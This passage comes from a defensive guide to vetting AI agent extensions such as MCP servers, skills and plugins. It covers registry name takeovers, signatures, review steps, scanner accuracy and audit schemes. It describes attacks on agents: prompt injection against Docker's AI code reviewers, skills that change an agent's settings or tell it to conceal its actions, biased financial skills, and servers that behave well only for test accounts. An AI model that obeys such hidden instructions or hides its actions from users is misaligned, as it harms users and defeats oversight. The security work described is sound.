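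In the MCP Registry, a GitHub user called alice can publish under "io.github.alice", but only someone with the Owner role in an organisation can publish under the organisation's name. Ordinary membership used to be enough, but the registry changed the rule so that ordinary members could not publish or overwrite the organisation's servers. Neither of the registry's methods checks legal identity, so a name in the registry shows which account or domain published a server but not who controls that account or domain.

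An account name can also pass to a new owner. GitHub releases the name of a deleted account after 90 days, and a renamed account's old name becomes available to others. Whoever registers the old name can recreate the repository at the address a store still lists. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, examined four registries that link to servers hosted elsewhere. They found 212 listings open to takeover because the owner had deleted the account and 304 because the owner had renamed it.

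Skill stores have the same problem. *Context Matters* identified 121 skills that attackers could take over through seven abandoned repositories. The true number may be higher, because the researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars. One of the 121 skills had 2,032 downloads, though the median was 25. The researchers registered the old account names themselves to keep attackers out. In the affected stores, Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory, users' installation tools downloaded the files from GitHub. ClawHub faces less of this risk because it hosts its own copies.

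A store can reduce the risk from a GitHub account name changing hands by hosting the reviewed files and recording the permanent numeric ID that GitHub gives each account. If the ID behind a name changes, the store should treat the new owner as a different publisher. Checking the ID doesn't help against stolen credentials. In server configurations published on one registry, Li and Gao found nine GitHub access tokens, five of them still valid in July 2025. Anyone who copied a valid token might have been able to change the owner's repositories.

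An attacker can use a lookalike name without a takeover. On npm, the main store for JavaScript packages, Li and Gao found 408 groups of MCP packages whose names differed only in an added part such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6% of the groups, different developers maintained the packages. Most of these packages may be harmless, but a user can't tell from the names which one is official. Li and colleagues note that neither users nor agents check a publisher's identity cryptographically before they choose a skill.

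### What a signature proves

To sign an extension, the publisher's software computes a hash of the files and combines it with a private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed those files and that nobody has changed them since. Signing doesn't check what the files do, so even a program that steals passwords can have a valid signature.

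The public key also needs a link to a name, which a certificate provides. The certificate's issuer checks who the applicant is and vouches that the key belongs to them. If the issuer accepts a stolen identity, as Microsoft's signing service apparently did for Fox Tempest, every signature made with that key carries the false name.

Malicious code can carry the right key and the right name. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from SLSA, the project behind a widely used standard for software build records, describes an attack on the TanStack web libraries on 11 May 2026. The attackers got their code into TanStack's automated release process, took its publishing credential and released 84 malicious package files. The signed build records correctly named TanStack's repository and release process, so a user who checked them would have found nothing wrong. Checking these records does catch an outsider who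 uploads a package with a familiar name, because the outsider can't produce a record from the genuine repository.

A signature on an extension's files doesn't cover a remote server. An encrypted connection shows only that the host reached the address it asked for, and a malicious site can have a valid certificate for its own address. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) proposes that each server publish a short signed statement of who runs it and how sensitive the data it handles may be. The host would check the signature against a fixed list of keys the operator accepts before calling any tool.

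Metere found in testing that an earlier version of the scheme did not properly tie a statement to its server, so an attacker could have reused a genuine statement elsewhere. The signed statement can now list the addresses where it is valid, but the list is optional. A store that adopts the scheme should require it. Metere also says that the scheme does not stop an accepted server from misusing the tools it is allowed to offer. Few operators can rely on the scheme yet, because public servers such as Google's don't publish these statements.

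### Altered extensions that kept their badge

A verified badge can also appear on files that nobody checked. In May and June 2025, the security company OX Security tested extensions for code editors. Its report *Can You Trust That Verified Symbol?* explains that Visual Studio Code looks up an extension's identifier in Microsoft's marketplace to determine whether the extension is verified. The researchers copied the identifier of a verified extension into their own and added a command that opened the calculator. The lookup returned the status of the genuine extension, so the editor showed the badge on theirs.

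Similar changes worked in Visual Studio, IntelliJ IDEA and Cursor. The demonstration required the user to install a file from outside the official store, which The Hacker News' *New Flaw in IDEs Like Visual Studio* (2025) calls a classic case of sideloading abuse. Microsoft replied that the behaviour was by design and that signature checks would keep such files out of its marketplace. OX Security could still reproduce the problem on 29 June 2025. JetBrains, which makes IntelliJ IDEA, said its editor warns users who install a plugin by hand. Cursor said it did not verify extension signatures.

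Microsoft is right that the official store was never at risk, but users see the badge in the editor. The host should hash the installed files itself and show "verified" only if the hash matches the review record. It should repeat this check each time it loads the extension, because files can change after installation.

### Accountability and the burden on small authors

An identity check lets a store act against a publisher as well as an extension. When one extension turns out to be malicious, the store can suspend everything else from the same publisher and refuse a new account in that name. The check also gives victims someone to pursue. Bans will work better if stores share them, because criminals can switch to another service. After Microsoft disabled its accounts, for example, Fox Tempest tried to move its customers to another company's signing service.

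Google wants Android developers to register even if they distribute apps outside its own store, Google Play, and the plan has exposed the drawbacks of identity checks. Its schedule set 30 September 2026 as the start for participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and 2027 for a global expansion. IlSoftware.it's *Android Developer Verification* (2026) reports Google's main argument, that it finds over 50 times more malware from outside sources than on Google Play. But Google Play also screens the apps themselves, so the comparison can't show how much identity checks contribute.

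Biometric Update's *Fight over developer ID verification reshapes Android debate* covers an open letter from civil rights and open-source groups opposing the plan. The groups argue that registration deters volunteers and small teams, and that a central database of names could endanger people who build privacy tools or live under repressive governments. The campaign Keep Android Open also objects to the fee and to having to provide government ID and accept Google's terms.

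The fee is the smallest of these problems. It's FOSS's *Google Says Developer Verification Makes Android Safer* reports a one-time $25 fee and a free account for students and hobbyists that requires no government ID. Google's *Android developer verification* gives a limit of 20 devices for those accounts. Google also planned a way for experienced users to install apps from unverified developers, so the rules are looser than the campaign suggests.

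The risk that identity checks will expose publishers' personal data is harder to address. *Context Matters* found that ClawHub's programming interface revealed the email address behind each publisher's GitHub account, which neither GitHub profiles nor ClawHub's website normally show. A leak of passport scans would be far worse. A store should therefore keep the result of an identity check and delete the documents wherever the law allows.

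These costs justify asking for an author's legal identity before calling an extension "verified", but not before allowing it to be published. An anonymous author can still offer an unverified extension, and the host can run it with tight limits.

### A route to "verified" for anonymous authors

The publisher is whoever releases an extension and answers for it, and that need not be its author. An anonymous author can therefore reach "verified" through a sponsor, such as an open-source foundation:

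1. The author proves control of the repository and signs every release with the same key, so the sponsor knows that the releases have one source.
2. The sponsor passes the legal identity and domain checks.
3. The sponsor builds the extension from the public source on its own machines and publishes it under its own name. For a skill that is only text, it copies the files and records their hash.
4. An independent reviewer examines that version, and the label names both parties: "Published by Example Foundation. Author 'kestrel': identity not checked."

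Parts of this already exist. The Android store F-Droid rebuilds many of its apps from source, and SLSA recommends independent "rebuilders" because a compromise of the author's build system doesn't spread to the rebuilders' systems. But a sponsor takes on work and blame for someone else's code, so probably only popular extensions will find one. A store could act as sponsor, but then someone outside the store would have to do the review. For small authors who don't mind being identified, individual verification should be enough without a sponsor, and stores should offer it free.

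### Minimum identity evidence for each grade

| Grade | Minimum identity evidence |
|---|---|
| Unverified | None. The host records where the files came from and their hash, and marks the publisher's name "not checked". |
| Verified | The confirmed legal identity of the publisher or sponsor, shown under the exact name the store checked. Proof that the same party controls the repository and, for a remote server, its domain. A hash that the host matches to the review record. |
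| Restricted | The evidence for its finding, verified or unverified. If the extension keeps a sensitive power such as making payments, the publisher's legal identity as well. |
| Trusted | Everything required for "verified", plus the operator's own confirmation through a contact it already has, such as the account manager named in a contract. For an in-house extension, a named employee who answers for it. |

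The store should repeat the repository and domain checks for every new version, and the legal identity check whenever the publisher changes its name or owner.

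## Reviewing the code and the instructions

Northgate Tools could pass every identity check and still publish an Invoice Sorter that leaks bank details, on purpose or by mistake. The store's reviewer therefore has to examine the package itself before marking version 1.4.2 verified. The reviewer starts with the quick, mechanical steps and leaves the slow ones that need judgement until last.

### The review step by step

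The reviewer begins by listing every file and recording its hash. The list must include images, archives, compiled programs and hidden files, because a script can open files that the main instructions never mention. Any file that nobody can read in full counts as an unresolved finding. ClawHub avoids part of this problem by refusing archives and compiled programs. According to *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, this rule blocks many attacks and is only a small inconvenience to honest authors.

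Next, the reviewer compares the extension's stated purpose with the powers it requests. Invoice Sorter requests permission to read mail and save files, which fits its purpose. If it also requested permission to send mail, Northgate would have to justify the request or remove it. OpenAI's *Plugin submission errors* shows how a store can make developers do some of this work. They must state whether each tool on an MCP server only reads, whether it reaches outside systems and whether it can destroy data, and justify each answer. Skills carry no binding declaration of this kind, as Li and colleagues point out, so the reviewer must compile the list of powers from the files.

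The reviewer is looking for powers that the description doesn't explain, so a sensitive power is not a finding by itself. An email summariser, for example, has to send its summaries somewhere. In the ClawHub data, Koc and colleagues count 2,192 skills with a warning about data leaving the user's machine, and more than half of them still received a clean verdict. One skill for controlling Roku televisions came from a known OpenClaw maintainer and did what it promised, but it also accepted commands through the messaging service Telegram without properly disclosing this. ClawHub rated it suspicious, although nothing suggested malice.

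Software then scans the code for known malware, known vulnerabilities and dangerous patterns, such as a script that collects passwords. The scan must include dependencies, the outside packages that the extension installs. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that 607 of the 703 malicious skills they examined from ClawHub relied on a fake prerequisite program. A reviewer therefore can't verify an extension without obtaining and scanning everything it installs. Lists of known vulnerabilities also miss new behaviour. Docker cites a malicious imitation of an email tool in which one added line copied outgoing messages to the attacker.

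After the scan, a reviewer has to read the natural-language instructions and work out what an agent following them would do. Warning signs include steps unrelated to the task, orders to hide something from the user, and changes to the agent's own settings. Guo and colleagues describe a skill that altered Claude Code's settings so that every later session downloaded and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Another skill told the agent not to explain what it was doing. The reviewer should also check every outside address against the documentation, as Unit 42 recommends.

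Any finding still in doubt goes to a person who can refuse the extension. Koc and colleagues suggest that reviewers record separate answers about the extension's purpose, its privileges, where it sends data, how it handles secrets and whether it contains hidden instructions. The store can derive a verdict from these answers, and a second reviewer can see exactly where they disagree with the first.

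### Anthropic's three outcomes

Anthropic checks each version of a plugin against its directory rules and runs a security scan. The scan has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Passes every check | The developer can ask for publication. By default, an Anthropic reviewer then publishes the version. |
| Held for a reviewer | An Anthropic reviewer reads the version, which can go live only if the reviewer clears it. |
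| Doesn't pass | The developer sees which rules the version breaks and, for a failed security scan, the category of the finding if the scan recorded one. |

The middle outcome is the most useful part of the design, because the scanner doesn't have to label an unclear case "safe" or "malicious". But a listing doesn't show that a person read the code. Anthropic says its reviewers read held versions. For versions that pass, it describes only publishing them, and some later versions can go live without that publishing step.

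Anthropic's plugin FAQ doesn't list the steps of the additional quality and safety review behind the "Anthropic Verified" badge. An operator would need to know who read which files, and what they looked for, before treating the badge as equal to the "verified" grade defined here.

### Docker's AI reviewers

In December 2025, Docker introduced AI reviewers for new local MCP servers and for proposed updates to existing ones. The reviewers are two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They look for risky behaviour in the code, write a report and attach a severity label.

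A reviewing agent is itself open to prompt injection. A comment in the code could tell it to approve a dangerous change or to reveal the store's passwords. Docker therefore treats the agents as untrusted and runs them in an isolated container:

- The agent receives a temporary copy of the code that it can read but not change.
- It has no direct internet access.
- The keys for the AI service stay outside the container, where a separate program adds them to the agent's requests.
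- The agent can write only to one output folder. Docker's software takes two files with fixed names from it, the report and the labels, and deletes everything else.

These limits protect Docker's systems and secrets but not the verdict, because an agent that has followed a hidden instruction can still write "low risk" in its report.

A critical finding blocks the change. High and medium findings produce a warning, while low and informational findings pass. When Docker described the system, its staff read the reports and made the final decision, but the company planned to approve most updates automatically after tuning the criteria. Even then, a person should review high-severity findings, because the current rules only warn about them.

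### What ClawHub's screening missed

After the campaign of early 2026, ClawHub added its own scanner, ClawScan, and VirusTotal, which runs dozens of antivirus engines. Unit 42 found five malicious skills, of three kinds, unblocked between February and May.

Two skills installed programs that steal data from Macs. They used the same kind of fake prerequisite as more than 300 skills in the original campaign, yet one of them had a "Pass" from ClawHub's audit in mid-May. A third skill delivered the earlier campaign's malware in a package built to avoid examination. It was still available in May, although the security company JFrog had disclosed it in March.

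The remaining two were financial schemes. One posed as an adviser on banks and brokers, but made the agent fetch about 60 products from the publisher's website and always recommend them through the publisher's referral links. The other had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet before the launch of a new token, so the operator could buy first at the lowest price. Antivirus engines aren't designed to recognise biased financial advice, but a person who reads the instructions and asks who profits from the links has a good chance of noticing it.

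OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The five cases show gaps in the screening, but we can't calculate a miss rate without the number of skills examined.

### How common bad skills are

The large surveys measure different things. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, scanned 31,132 skills from two other stores and reported at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. That figure includes careless habits, such as not specifying an exact package version, as well as attacks. Only 5.2% had a high-severity pattern, which the researchers consider a strong sign of malicious intent. Measured against manual labels, their scanner was right in 86.7% of its flags and found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills.

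Confirmed malicious skills are much rarer. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws on an earlier study that confirmed 157 of 98,380 skills as malicious, or 0.16%. This is a minimum, because the earlier study ran only the skills that an initial scan had flagged (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026, *The Devil Wears Markdown*). Still, the gap between 5.2% and 0.16% suggests that most skills with a high-severity pattern are not attacks.

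### A worked example

The share of malicious submissions, called the base rate, largely determines what a scanner's result means. Suppose a store receives 10,000 submissions and 3% are malicious. Its scanner catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Legitimate | 485 | 9,215 | 9,700 |
| Total | 755 | 9,245 | 10,000 |

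Thirty malicious extensions pass, so about 1 in 308 accepted extensions is malicious, down from 1 in 33 among all submissions. But a company that installs 100 accepted extensions at random still has about a 28% chance of getting at least one malicious one.

Of the 755 flagged submissions, 270 (36%) are malicious. Most flags are false alarms because legitimate submissions far outnumber malicious ones. At half an hour per flagged submission, one person would need more than nine working weeks to check them all.

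When malicious extensions are rarer, an even smaller share of flags is correct. At the end of May, about 0.3% of skills on ClawHub had an automated verdict of malicious. At that base rate, only about 5% of the same scanner's flags would be correct.

### Measured detection and false-alarm rates

Real scanners do worse than the one in the example. Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner set-ups on 3,944 malicious and 4,000 benign skills, and none caught at least 90% of the malicious skills while flagging no more than 5% of the benign ones. The last two columns below apply the measured rates of five set-ups to the imaginary store's 10,000 submissions.

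| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Benign skills wrongly flagged | Malicious submissions that pass, out of 300 | Share of flagged submissions that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 90% | 5% | 30 | 36% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% | 5 | 11% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 22 | 7% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 40 | 15% |
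| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 214 | 30% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 235 | 87% |

Scanners that use a language model catch more malicious skills because they can analyze the instructions and scripts together. They also flag many legitimate skills that install helper programs or request access keys. Almost every skill VirusTotal flags is malicious, but it misses nearly four in five malicious skills.

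Attacks written purely as instructions are the hardest to catch. AI-Infra-Guard detected 99.2% of attacks carried in code but 74.8% of those carried in instructions. It caught only 35.8% of attacks meant to slip biased or false content into the agent's answers.

The choice of test set can reverse the ranking. VirusTotal caught 87.9% of the 703 skills from real attacks, because most of them delivered ordinary malware and two accounts had published 81% of them. Guo and colleagues generated most of the other malicious skills with software to cover a wider range of attacks. Results on the real set therefore mainly show how well a scanner detects one past campaign, while the full set is broader but partly artificial. A store should ask for results on both sets.

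Cisco's scanner, run without a language model, had very different results in three benchmarks. When Truong-Le and colleagues counted any single alert as a detection, the scanner caught 91% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 55% of benign ones. In Guo and colleagues' test, the figures were 35.6% and 9.6%. When Wang and colleagues gave it only the main instruction file and counted only high or critical alerts, they were 2.5% and 1.1%. A detection rate therefore means little without the alert threshold, the files scanned and the test set.

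Wang and colleagues also trained simple text classifiers and tested them on skills from sources they hadn't seen. The best one still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills, but its false-alarm rate rose from 9.4% on familiar sources to 62.4%. It had apparently learned to treat an unfamiliar style as a sign of malice. For the same reason, a vendor's figures from its own collection may not hold for another store.

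Adding evidence of what a skill does when it runs gave the best balance in these tests between catching malicious skills and not flagging benign ones. Truong-Le and colleagues gave a language model the results of a code scan and a sandbox run, and it caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of 60 benign ones. When it had only the skill's content to judge, the same system caught 54 and wrongly flagged 21. The sample is small, so the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 18%. At the measured rate of 8%, the imaginary store would still accept 45 malicious extensions, and 24% of its flags would be correct.

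### Why combining scanners doesn't settle it

A store that runs several scanners has to decide how many must flag a skill before it acts. Koc and colleagues found that at least one of three scanners flagged 52.8% of the skills on ClawHub, which is far too many to block or to check by hand. All three scanners flagged only 0.69%.

The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the skills that ClawHub finally rated malicious. SkillSpector, an NVIDIA scanner that examines instructions and declared powers, flagged only 6.8% of those but 75.3% of the skills rated suspicious. Requiring the scanners to agree would discard most of each scanner's useful warnings. No scanner flagged 24.3% of the skills rated malicious; for those, ClawScan relied on other information, such as where the skill came from.

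It makes more sense to treat each kind of warning differently. A match with known malware can block a submission immediately, since such matches are rarely false alarms. A warning about broad powers should send the submission back to the comparison of purpose and powers, and then to a person if the publisher can't explain the request.

### When a legitimate skill looks malicious

Trail of Bits found that Anthropic's own skills for Microsoft Office files each contain a script that makes the office program LibreOffice load extra code when it starts, a technique that malware also uses. The script is most likely there to get around a restriction in Anthropic's sandbox. In Cisco's scanner, a fixed rule rated the risk medium, but the language model rated it low based on the explanation in the skill.

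The explanation is plausible, but a malicious author could write one just as convincing, so a reviewer should check it against something outside the package, such as the sandbox's documentation. The alert also deserved attention because, as Trail of Bits points out, the script could run an attacker's code if the attacker had already placed a file in the sandbox. Honest authors can publish unsafe code, so good intent isn't enough to close a finding.

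Security tools cause a similar problem. Liu and colleagues' scanner reported vulnerabilities in 67.4% of skills for security testing, partly because such tools are supposed to probe systems and handle attack code. Scanners can also flag ordinary skills that use the same vocabulary. *SkillGate* (2026) reports that in a test of 1,500 benign files, the scanner ClawVet wrongly flagged 50.4%, and SkillScanner wrongly flagged 17.4% at its best setting without a language model.

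Comparing a flagged skill with the rest of its GitHub project can clear up many of these cases. *Context Matters* describes a language model doing this for 2,887 cases from stores other than ClawHub in which two scanners had flagged a skill. Only 15 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious. The check costs about one cent per skill, so a store can easily afford it.

The 0.52% figure probably underestimates the share of flagged skills that are malicious. The model received only short extracts from each project, and an attacker can build a project that looks respectable. Two researchers checked 18 of the projects by hand and judged all of them benign, but with a sample that small, the malicious share could still be as high as about 15%. The method is a good way to decide which flagged skills a person should read first, but it shouldn't be used to clear them automatically.

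### Repeated attempts

Attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing review and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Anthropic allows an organisation ten new submissions in 24 hours, so an attacker could make all ten in a day.

The attacker's real chance is below 65% because the attempts aren't independent. Ten identical copies sent to the same scanner will mostly get the same result, so sending ten is little better than sending one. A store can also suspend the publisher after the first detection.

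An attacker can improve the chance of getting through by changing each submission in response to the last rejection, and a method that works once will probably work again until the store changes its scanner. In June 2026, Trail of Bits reported that it had got malicious skills past the scanners of ClawHub, Cisco and Skills.sh, and that three of the four skills took less than an hour to devise and build.

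Specific feedback helps honest developers fix mistakes, but it also shows attackers what the scan detected. For example, Anthropic may tell a developer that a plugin "Sends data to an undisclosed destination". Anthropic limits this risk by rejecting a new plugin that fails the security scan and scanning it again only if the developer resubmits it. A store could go further and require a person to review everything from a publisher after a second security failure.

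### What a clean scan can support

A clean scan is reasonable evidence against crude attacks, such as known malware and careless copies of old campaigns, although Unit 42's cases show that some of these still pass. It justifies labeling an extension "scanned", with the scanner's name, version and date. It isn't enough for "verified", because many scanners miss attacks that consist only of instructions, and none can confirm that a power serves the user's purpose.

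For "verified", a named person should read all the instructions and scripts in the version under review. The review record should contain the file list, the comparison of the extension's purpose with its powers, the scan results, and a written reason for closing each finding. The instructions are often short. The median instruction file among ClawHub's clean skills has 3,955 characters, or roughly 650 words. Scripts take longer to read, and *Context Matters* found them in 44.1% of ClawHub's skills but in no more than 15.7% of those from each of the other sources.

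These benchmarks tested only software, so they don't measure how often human reviewers detect attacks. A tired reviewer may well miss an attack that a scanner would catch, so reading should supplement the scan. The host also needs to limit what a verified extension can do, in case both the reviewer and the scanner miss something, and the files need a new review after any change.

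## Testing behaviour and commissioning an outside audit

A reviewer can learn what Invoice Sorter's code and instructions could lead an agent to do by reading all of its files. But someone has to run the extension and record what happens to find out how a particular model will respond to those instructions and what Northgate's server will send back.

Bhardwaj makes the strongest case for what analysis can achieve without running a skill. The method assigns one of four access levels (none, read, write or admin) to each resource a skill uses. If it rates a skill as safe, it issues a machine-checkable certificate that the skill can't exceed its declared capabilities. The certificate covers only the behaviour the analysis models. On a benchmark of 270 malicious and 270 benign skills, the tool flagged no benign ones, but its accuracy score implies that it missed about 20 malicious ones.

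MCP servers are harder to judge from their documentation. As Bhardwaj points out, a server described as searching files may also run arbitrary commands, because the protocol describes a tool's inputs and outputs but not the powers it needs. With a remote server, the reviewer may not have the code.

Running an extension shows only what it did during the test. Malicious code that waits a month before stealing anything will pass a test run on the first day, so testing has to supplement reading the code.

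### OpenAI's eight test cases

OpenAI requires exactly five positive and three negative test cases when a plugin with an MCP server first goes through review. A positive case consists of a prompt, the tools the plugin should call and the result the reviewer should see. A negative case is a request the plugin should not carry out, with the reason and the expected refusal, question or safe alternative.

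OpenAI's example is a plugin that searches notes. In one positive case, the user asks for notes about a product launch, and the plugin should return them with links. In another, the user asks about a project that isn't in the notes, and the plugin should report that it found nothing. The negative cases are requests to transfer $100, delete all the notes and open a workspace the user can't access.

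The developer writes all eight cases, runs them before submitting, records a video of them and gives OpenAI a test account with sample data. Plugins that contain only skills need neither test cases nor a video, although attacks written purely as instructions are the hardest for scanners to detect.

Eight test cases can show that a plugin works and that its main functions match their descriptions. They also let the reviewer check whether a tool marked "read-only" changes anything. That check matters more now that OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* no longer require developers to justify these markings.

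Rare failures are easy to miss with so few cases. If n randomly chosen tasks all go well, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The last column of the table below shows how often an extension that misbehaves in 2% of tasks would pass.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the failure rate | Chance that a 2% failure rate goes unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 94% |
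| 8 | 31% | 85% |
| 59 | 5% | 30% |
| 299 | 1% | 0.2% |

Even these figures make OpenAI's cases look better than they are, because the developer chose the cases. A malicious developer also knows the test account's login, so their server can recognise the account and behave well whenever someone uses it. A reviewer should therefore repeat some cases from an ordinary account that the developer doesn't know about.

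### Writing harder cases

Some negative cases are too easy to be informative. A notes plugin with no payment tool can't transfer $100, whatever the model does.

A better test for Invoice Sorter would put hostile text where the extension will read it. The reviewer could send the test mailbox an invoice with a line telling the agent to copy every attachment to a public folder. The extension passes if it returns the correct total and copies nothing.

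Another test uses decoy data. The reviewer puts an invented bank account number in the mailbox, records all outgoing traffic and searches it for the number. An attacker could encrypt the number to avoid the search, so any connection to an undeclared address should count as a failure too.

The reviewer should run each case many times, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Software can do most of this work, so 300 runs is realistic for an extension that can send email or make payments.

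### Metere's matching test

Metere proposes a test in which the extension runs among agents that have been told to do damage. It has four steps:

1. The tester creates a set of small files with names like those of real company documents and records the hash of each.
2. The tester sets up several agents with prompts that push them towards destructive acts. A "cleaner" proposes deleting old files, a "consolidator" merges files by editing them, an "auditor" marks records as audited, and a "critic" repeats whichever destructive proposal is current. The prompts don't explain the host's rules.
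3. In each round, every agent makes one tool call. The host sends irreversible calls to an approver, which can be a person or a written policy, and logs the request, the decision and the outcome.
4. The tester compares the changes in the files with the log.

D is the set of changes observed by comparing the files before and after the run. S is the set of irreversible actions that the host approved and completed, according to the log. Each entry in either set is an operation and its target, such as "delete march.pdf". The extension passes only if D and S match exactly, including the number of times each entry appears.

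Suppose the approver lets Invoice Sorter delete march.pdf and overwrite totals.csv, and the log records both actions as completed. S is then the same in every row below.

| What happened | D, the observed changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both approved actions took place | Delete march.pdf, overwrite totals.csv | Pass |
| The extension also deleted april.pdf without asking | Delete march.pdf, overwrite totals.csv, delete april.pdf | Fail: a change without approval |
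| The overwrite silently failed | Delete march.pdf | Fail: a log entry without a change |
| The overwrite hit budget.csv instead | Delete march.pdf, overwrite budget.csv | Fail: the wrong target |
| The extension wrote a false total to totals.csv | Delete march.pdf, overwrite totals.csv | Pass |
| The extension also read bank details and secretly sent them out | Delete march.pdf, overwrite totals.csv | Pass |

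Metere acknowledges the problem in the last two rows. The rule doesn't check the content of a change, and it misses data that leaves through a channel outside both the files and the log. Silent data theft is the main danger for the finance team, so the matching test can't replace the decoy test.

A pass doesn't show that the actions were harmless. If the approver accepts every request, the agents can delete all the files and the two sets will still match. The tester should also compare each action with the task and the declared capabilities.

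The definitions need one fix before a store adopts them. D includes every change to the files, but S includes only irreversible actions, so a saved edit that the host could undo would count as unexplained. The host should also log completed reversible changes and add them to S.

### What Metere's results show

Metere first tested the rule in simulations with 10, 50 or 200 files, 2, 4 or 8 agents, and 5, 10 or 25 rounds. Each of the 27 combinations ran 200 times without a fault and 200 times with each of four planted faults, for a total of 27,000 runs. The faults were a hidden write, a false log entry, an approved action that silently failed, and an action on the wrong target. The rule passed all 5,400 clean runs and caught all 21,600 faults.

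By definition, each of these faults makes D and S differ, so a program that compares the sets correctly will catch it. The result is good evidence that the program works, but because the test software planted the faults, it is no evidence about the safety of real skills.

In the second experiment, language models from ten families wrote 9,724 payloads (the content of requested actions) for the messaging services Discord and Telegram. Of these, 4,816 were meant as attacks and 4,908 were legitimate.

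| Version of the host | Attacks blocked | Legitimate payloads wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Without the added protections | 0% | 0% |
| Open-source version, with the matching rule, a log and a scanner for sensitive data | 76.3% | 0.0% |
| Full version, which adds a behaviour monitor | 80.2% | 0.6% |

Metere attributes the misses to the attacking models, which sometimes refused, produced broken output or wrote something harmless. The host caught every payload that did contain a fault of the expected kind. But the rule is designed to detect those kinds of fault, so the perfect score is close to circular. The full version also blocked about 190 attack payloads that the open-source version let through. Either some of those were harmful, or the monitor blocked harmless ones.

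Metere works for Enclawed, the company behind the host in this experiment. The test software and the data are public, so an independent team could repeat the work with skills from a real store. Until someone does, a store can reasonably use the matching test to check its host's log, but should not treat a pass as proof that an extension is safe.

### Google's assessment of apps that read private data

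Tests on the user's side can't show what happens to an email after it reaches the publisher's server. Someone has to examine the server. Several large platforms already require or offer this kind of assessment for ordinary apps.

Google's *Restricted scope verification* requires an approved outside assessor to examine any app that requests Google's most sensitive permissions and can access users' data from or through a third-party server. The assessor follows the Cloud Application Security Assessment (CASA), a standard from the App Defense Alliance, an industry group that Google, Meta and Microsoft support.

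The assessor checks whether the app handles data securely and can delete it when a user asks, according to Google's *Security Assessment*. The requirements come from a widely used standard for web application security. App Defense Alliance's *Update 03-29-2023* (2023) cut them from 134 to 73 and required apps to meet all 73.

CASA has two assurance levels with the same requirements. App Defense Alliance's *Assurance Levels* explains that only the method of assessment differs, and that the platform, not the developer, chooses the level. The Alliance recommends choosing based on the sensitivity of the data, the number of users, the platform's tolerance for risk and any warning signs. At the higher level, AL2, a laboratory tests the app, its infrastructure and the places where it stores user data.

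It is less clear who does the testing at AL1. The Alliance labels both levels "Lab Tested - Lab Verified", but DeepStrike's *Google CASA Security Assessment 2025* says that at AL1 the developer runs the tests and a laboratory reviews the evidence. DeepStrike's description fits the large price difference better. An operator who receives an AL1 letter should ask who ran the tests.

App Defense Alliance's *CASA Authorized Assessors* listed nine firms in October 2025. One of them, TAC Security, charges from $675 for a single AL1 assessment and $5,400 for AL2. It promises results in two to three weeks for the basic AL1 plan and two to four weeks for AL2. Google estimates that restricted-scope verification takes six weeks but doesn't guarantee it.

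The assessment is valid for 12 months. Google's *Annual Recertification* requires a comprehensive new test each year even if the app hasn't changed, and a new restricted permission can also trigger a reassessment.

CASA is a good model for checking Northgate's server, but it doesn't test AI extensions. A server can meet every CASA requirement and still pass the agent an email with hostile instructions. The Alliance was still developing its AI assessment in May 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *App Defense Alliance Launches Certified Products Portal* (2026).

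### Microsoft 365 Certification

Microsoft certifies apps, add-ins and agents that connect to Microsoft 365, including extensions for its Copilot assistant. The scope is broader than CASA's because analysts also examine how the publisher runs its business systems. They ask for evidence of staff training, software updates, incident plans and data retention, among other things.

The publisher has 14 days to submit documents that define the scope, then 60 days to provide evidence for each applicable control. An analyst can extend the second stage by up to 60 days. An app that connects to services Microsoft doesn't manage also needs a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in. An independent company must repeat this test every year.

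Some failures end the assessment regardless of the overall score. They include requesting more access than the app needs and not requiring multi-factor authentication for administrators. A store for AI extensions should copy this approach because it avoids the main flaw in Bhardwaj's trust score, which lets a good reputation make up for a critical violation.

Analysts check only a sample of the publisher's systems. Microsoft's guideline is to sample four when there are more than 30 components. If ten of a publisher's 200 servers lack security updates, a random sample of four would miss all ten about 81% of the time. The real chance of missing the problem may be lower, because Microsoft selects samples by type and location instead of purely at random and may enlarge them if it finds differences.

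The certification includes a "Responsible AI" check. The analyst compares the publisher's answers with the app's manifest to understand how the app works with Copilot and what it does on the customer's behalf. The check Microsoft describes is a review of documents, so an operator should still run the hostile-invoice test.

The price is unclear. Microsoft says in its certification FAQ that the programme is free and includes up to 12 days of penetration testing and two days of retesting. But Claranet's *Microsoft 365 App Compliance Certification* describes a fixed-price engagement with Claranet, the assessor Microsoft appointed, and separate charges for any penetration testing the publisher buys from Claranet. The FAQ may be out of date, so a publisher should get a quote before planning around a free assessment.

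Microsoft also offers a much lighter Publisher Attestation, in which developers answer questions about their own security. Microsoft checks the answers for consistency and for problems such as broken links. The attestation gives you a statement to hold the publisher to, but it isn't an audit.

### Salesforce's mandatory review

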